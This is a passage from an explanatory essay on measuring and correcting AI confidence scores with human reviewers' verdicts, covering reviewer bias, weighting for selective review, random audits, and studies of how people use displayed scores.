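Sinha and Pandey work for the company whose platform they studied, and all their data come from that platform. A more serious problem is that they count a prediction as right if a reviewer confirmed it, so their estimator learned to predict what reviewers do. If 640 of 1,000 predictions are right, and reviewers confirm all of those plus 70 of the 360 wrong ones, they confirm 710, or 71%, the same share as on the platform. An estimator that predicted confirmations perfectly would then overstate accuracy by 7 percentage points. The company could adjust for this, as for any imperfect verifier, but only if it had measured how often its reviewers miss errors.

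The researchers also left out every reviewer-client pair in which the reviewer had made no corrections. This is understandable, because a reviewer who never corrects anything may not be checking, but some of those clients may just have simple accounts. Because the exclusion depends on the reviewers' verdicts, the ECE on all the platform's transactions could be different.

Sinha and Pandey also tried to identify good reviewers from their behaviour, using a profile that rewarded moderate speed, few reversals of their own decisions and long runs of the same decision. To test the profile, they counted a correction as right if no other reviewer overturned it. They divided the pairings with few reversals into 1,211 they called expert, where 99.2% of corrections were right by this measure, and 577 they called overconfident, where 5.2% were. The overconfident group had the higher average rating on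 the profile, 76.2 against 70.1.

The gap between 99.2% and 5.2% is less informative than it looks, because the groups were defined by survival rate, with pairings at 85% or above in the expert group and the rest in the other. Even so, 5.2% is surprisingly low, since the second group could have averaged 70% under that cutoff.

It also seems to rest on very few corrections. Between 98.5% and 99.4% of corrections survived, whatever the reviewer's experience with the client. The platform had about 157,000 corrections, so if those rates apply to all of them, other reviewers overturned at most about 2,400. Even if all of these belonged to the overconfident group, that would be only about four per pairing. If a client changed its accounting categories, a colleague could easily reverse four corrections that had been right at the time.

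Sinha and Pandey conclude from the steady survival rates that good judgment is a stable trait that reviewers don't learn on the job. But a rate that starts near 99% can barely rise, and a correction counts as surviving even if nobody looks at it again. Sinha and Pandey acknowledge that reviewers' calibration might improve with regular feedback on outcomes, which ordinary work on the platform doesn't provide.

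Their finding about the behavioural profile is still useful, because a fast, decisive reviewer may be an expert or may be approving everything, and a firm can tell which only by checking some of that reviewer's verdicts. In another test, they simulated retraining the platform's model without the reviewers who almost never made corrections. The confirmation rate changed by only 0.31 points, so those reviewers' verdicts had contributed very little.

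### Blending the record with the raw score

A simpler way to use corrections is to blend the model's score with its past accuracy. Atreja, White and colleagues (2026), in *Pioneer Agent*, describe a system from Fastino Labs that keeps improving small language models after a firm has started using them. It records the model's accuracy for each label, such as each category of customer request, and adjusts new scores with the rule

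adjusted score = w × accuracy on record + (1 − w) × raw score,

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose the model gives a label 90% confidence but reviewers' corrections show that it is right only 60% of the time. With equal weights, the adjusted score is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75.

This halves the overconfidence, from 30 points to 15. In general, the rule reduces a label's signed gap by the share w. But it can also spoil scores that were already calibrated, as in this example with equal numbers of answers at two scores:

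| Raw score | Accuracy | Adjusted score | Adjusted score minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 0.75 | −15 points |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0.45 | +15 points |

Overall accuracy for the label is 60%, so the rule moves both scores towards 0.6. ECE rises from zero to 0.15, while the signed gap stays at zero.

The rule has this problem because it records accuracy by label and ignores how accuracy varies with the score. Increasing w as verdicts accumulate doesn't solve it, because at w = 1 every answer with the label gets the same score, 0.6. Blending is reasonable for a label with only a few verdicts. Once there are enough verdicts, the firm should fit accuracy as a function of the score, for example with Platt scaling.

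When a person corrects a prediction, Atreja and colleagues' system also applies the correction to similar unlabelled texts. This saves work, but it also spreads any mistaken correction. Fifty copies of one correction contain much less information than fifty separate judgments, so a firm should leave the copies out when it measures calibration.

Bad corrections can also make the model itself worse. Atreja and colleagues simulated a firm that retrained its model on all its logs, which contained more and more corrupted inputs. People corrected only about 70% of the failures on these inputs, so the model trained on its own wrong answers for the rest. About half of the most harmful inputs, such as questions with a false premise, received a wrong correction. Over three rounds, accuracy on school maths problems fell from 71.6% to 64.7%. With their system, which filtered the logs, it rose from 75.9%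 to 81.2%. The comparison favours their system somewhat, because it could keep the old model when a new one was worse, while the simulated firm always switched.

### When reviewers see mostly doubtful answers

Atreja and colleagues note that reviewers are less likely to check errors made with high confidence. This follows from using scores to decide what needs review, and it distorts the outcome record. Suppose a firm reviews all 200 answers that its model marks as doubtful and a random 40 of the 800 marked as confident.

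| Answers | Number | Reviewed | Right among reviewed | Accuracy | Answers represented by each review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 200 | 200 | 100 | 50% | 1 |
| Confident | 800 | 40 | 36 | 90% | 20 |
| Together | 1,000 | 240 | 136 | 57% | |

The reviewed answers are 57% right, but most of them come from the doubtful group. To estimate accuracy for all 1,000, the firm has to weight each reviewed answer by the inverse of its chance of review:

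accuracy = (1/N) × Σ y_i / π_i.

Here N is the total number of answers, y_i is 1 if reviewed answer i is right and 0 if it is wrong, and π_i is the chance that the firm reviews it. The firm reviews every doubtful answer (π_i = 1) and each confident one with probability 0.05 (π_i = 0.05), so each reviewed confident answer counts as 20 answers. The estimate is (100 + 36 × 20)/1,000, or 82%.

If the firm used 57% as its accuracy on record in the blending rule, a raw score of 0.9 would drop to about 0.73. With the weighted figure, it would drop only to 0.86.

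Calculating accuracy separately for doubtful and confident answers also avoids this bias, as long as only the score affects the chance of review. In practice, other things often affect it. Suppose the firm chose the 40 confident answers for review because customers had complained about them, and only 12 were right. The weighted estimate would be (100 + 12 × 20)/1,000, or 34%. If the other 760 confident answers included only 12 errors, the true figure would be 86%. The estimate is too low because the firm assumed every confident answer had the same chance of review, when wrong answers had a much higher one.

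If the firm never reviews confident answers, it has no evidence about them. This would happen to the accounting platform if it released the 80% of transactions with the highest scores. Reviewers would see 200 of every 1,000 transactions and confirm only 15. The recorded accuracy would be 7.5%, when the real confirmation rate was about 74%. The estimator would also get no new outcomes for the released transactions, so the firm couldn't tell if errors on them had doubled.

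The firm therefore needs random audits, in which software picks some answers for review regardless of their scores. The audit rate can be higher in domains where errors are expensive, because the weights account for different rates. For each review, the firm should log the reason and the chance of selection, which it needs to calculate the weights.

Small audits give only rough estimates. In the example, the 82% has a margin of error of about 7 points, almost entirely because reviewers audited only 40 confident answers. Auditing 160 would cut the margin to between 3 and 4 points.

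### What people believe when they see no score

Most chatbot users see only the chatbot's text and have to judge from that how far to trust it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied these judgments in 301 people, using GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, which are now old models. Participants read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's token probabilities, which the participants couldn't see.

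The token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The participants' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60 when they saw the model's usual explanations. Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy. Part of that overestimate is probably the hard-easy effect, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of all the questions right.

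Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident but no better at recognising wrong answers. Answers that began with "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence. When the researchers looked only at responses whose stated confidence matched the model's token probabilities, people's estimates were better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones more accurately.

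But the participants' own answers to multiple-choice questions didn't improve. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help a reviewer who can't work out the right one. A firm that sends doubtful tax questions to people without tax training may get corrections worse than the original answers.

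### What people do with a score

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of telling people how reliable an AI system is. Its 272 participants judged from a short description whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. Four of the five groups also saw a prediction from a system that was right 80% of the time. Everyone learned the right answer after each decision.

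| What participants saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The prediction | 79.0% |
| The prediction and a statement that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| The prediction and its confidence score | 82.5% |
| The prediction, the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people working alone, and the difference between the two could easily be due to chance. The overall figure probably didn't help because, like a constant confidence score, it is the same for every case.

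The AI was wrong in eight of the 40 cases. Behzad and colleagues had chosen these cases so that the confidence score and the accuracy on similar cases were both below 80% in four of them, which was a useful warning, and both above 80% in the other four, which was misleading. In the four cases with a warning, the odds of following the AI were 39% lower for people who saw confidence scores, and 45% lower for people who saw accuracy on similar cases, than for people who saw only the prediction. In the four misleading cases, the odds were 2.8 times as high with confidence scores and 1.9 times as high with accuracy on similar cases.

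*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026) presents this experiment to physicians and describes showing the AI's accuracy on similar cases as especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. The original results don't support this well. When the AI was wrong but confident, seeing this information made people more likely to follow its prediction. It may have done less harm than a confidence score, but the difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant.

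Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. The 184 participants answered each of 20 puzzles alone, then saw a suggestion from a simulated AI system and could change their answer. The suggestions were right half the time and were labeled high, medium or low confidence.

In eight puzzles, the label was helpful, with high confidence on a right suggestion or low confidence on a wrong one, and participants' accuracy rose by 20 points after they saw the suggestion. In seven others, the label was misleading, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. Wrong suggestions with a high-confidence label led some people to give up a right answer. When a right suggestion had a low-confidence label, most people who started with a wrong answer still finished with a wrong one.

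Fregosi and colleagues compared labels that always identified the right suggestions, which they call calibrated, with labels that were always misleading, which they call miscalibrated. Real scores fall between these extremes, so improving a model's calibration would probably have a smaller effect. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) describes how some doctors who use AI for a second opinion rely on it too much and others too little.

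### Calibration alone may not change decisions

In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tested whether people act differently when a model's scores are calibrated. In one experiment, 150 people saw a probability of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people rated how likely they were to approve a loan, then saw the model's probability of repayment and could change their rating. Isotonic regression cut the ECE from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. It made almost no difference to people's trust in the model or to the correlation between their ratings and its predictions.

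The result for trust isn't surprising. Each participant saw 20 cases with their outcomes, and at 80% accuracy that gives a margin of error of about 18 points, so nobody could have noticed an average gap of 6 to 9 points. Correlation is also a poor test of whether people respond to calibration. If a firm lowered every score by 10 points and everyone became slightly less willing to cancel, decisions would change but the correlation could stay the same.

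Nizri and colleagues also tried a correction based on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. According to this theory, people treat a stated probability p as if it were

w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

With γ = 0.71, the value the researchers used, people treat 90% as if it were 79% and 10% as if it were 17%. The correction reverses this by displaying a calibrated 80% as more than 90%. In both experiments, people's ratings followed the predictions more closely with the correction than with calibrated scores alone.

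People who follow a prediction more closely don't necessarily make better decisions, though. The experiments with misleading scores suggest that exaggerated confidence would lead reviewers to approve more errors. An answer displayed at over 90% would also be right only 80% of the time, so the displayed scores would no longer be calibrated. If other software used them to decide which answers to release, it would release too many. A firm that wants to try such a correction should apply it only on the screen and keep the calibrated score in its records.

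### How a displayed score can prevent its own correction

People's judgments tend to stay close to the first figure or answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. The model's answer can anchor a reviewer, and a high confidence score may strengthen the effect. Errors the reviewer misses then enter the outcome record as correct answers.

For the table, suppose a model gives 1,000 answers a score of 95%, but only 800 are right. Suppose also that reviewers confirm every right answer, and that they catch 80% of the errors when they see no score but only 30% when they see the 95% score. Both catch rates are invented for illustration.

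| | No score shown | 95% shown |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 200 | 160 | 60 |
| Answers confirmed | 840 | 940 |
| Accuracy according to the record | 84% | 94% |
| Overconfidence according to the record | 11 points | 1 point |
| Actual overconfidence | 15 points | 15 points |

When reviewers see the score, the record makes it look almost perfectly calibrated. If a is the true accuracy and reviewers catch a share d of the errors, the record shows an accuracy of 1 − d(1 − a). An overconfident score c therefore looks exactly right when

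d = (1 − c)/(1 − a).

Here d is 0.05/0.20, or 25%. Reviewers who caught only a quarter of the errors would make this score look perfectly calibrated, however many answers they checked.

Low scores can have the opposite effect. Suppose reviewers see a score of 40% on each of 1,000 answers, of which 600 are right. Because they expect mistakes, they might catch 380 of the 400 errors but also change 150 of the right answers. They would confirm 470 answers, so the recorded accuracy would be 47% instead of 60%. In both cases, the recorded accuracy moves towards the displayed score. Recalibration then preserves most of the scores' original error, because it treats the reviewers' verdicts as the truth.

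Hiding scores from everyone would prevent this, but it would also remove information that helped people in Behzad and colleagues' experiment. A firm can instead show scores in everyday review and hide them in random audits. For a stricter audit, it can also hide the model's answer until reviewers have entered their own, the order participants followed in Fregosi and colleagues' experiment. The firm should also log what each reviewer saw, so it can compare correction rates with and without the score.

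The firm can also insert answers it knows are wrong. If reviewers catch 15 of 50 planted errors, they catch about 30%. In the example with 95% on the screen, they corrected 60 of 1,000 answers, so the estimated number of errors is 60/0.3, or 200. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. Obvious mistakes would make the reviewers look better than they are, and the firm would underestimate how many errors it was missing.

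A firm can also have two people check the same answers without seeing each other's verdicts. Suppose the first finds 60 errors and the second finds 50, with 25 found by both. The second reviewer caught 25 of the first's 60 errors, or about 42%. If the second reviewer caught the same share of all errors, there are about 120 (50/0.42), of which the two found 85. The true number is probably higher, because both reviewers are likely to miss the same difficult errors. Second reviews also need to include answers that the first reviewer confirmed, since an overconfident score causes the most harm there. Sinha and Pandey's survival measure covers only corrections, so it can't show how often the bookkeepers approved a mistake.
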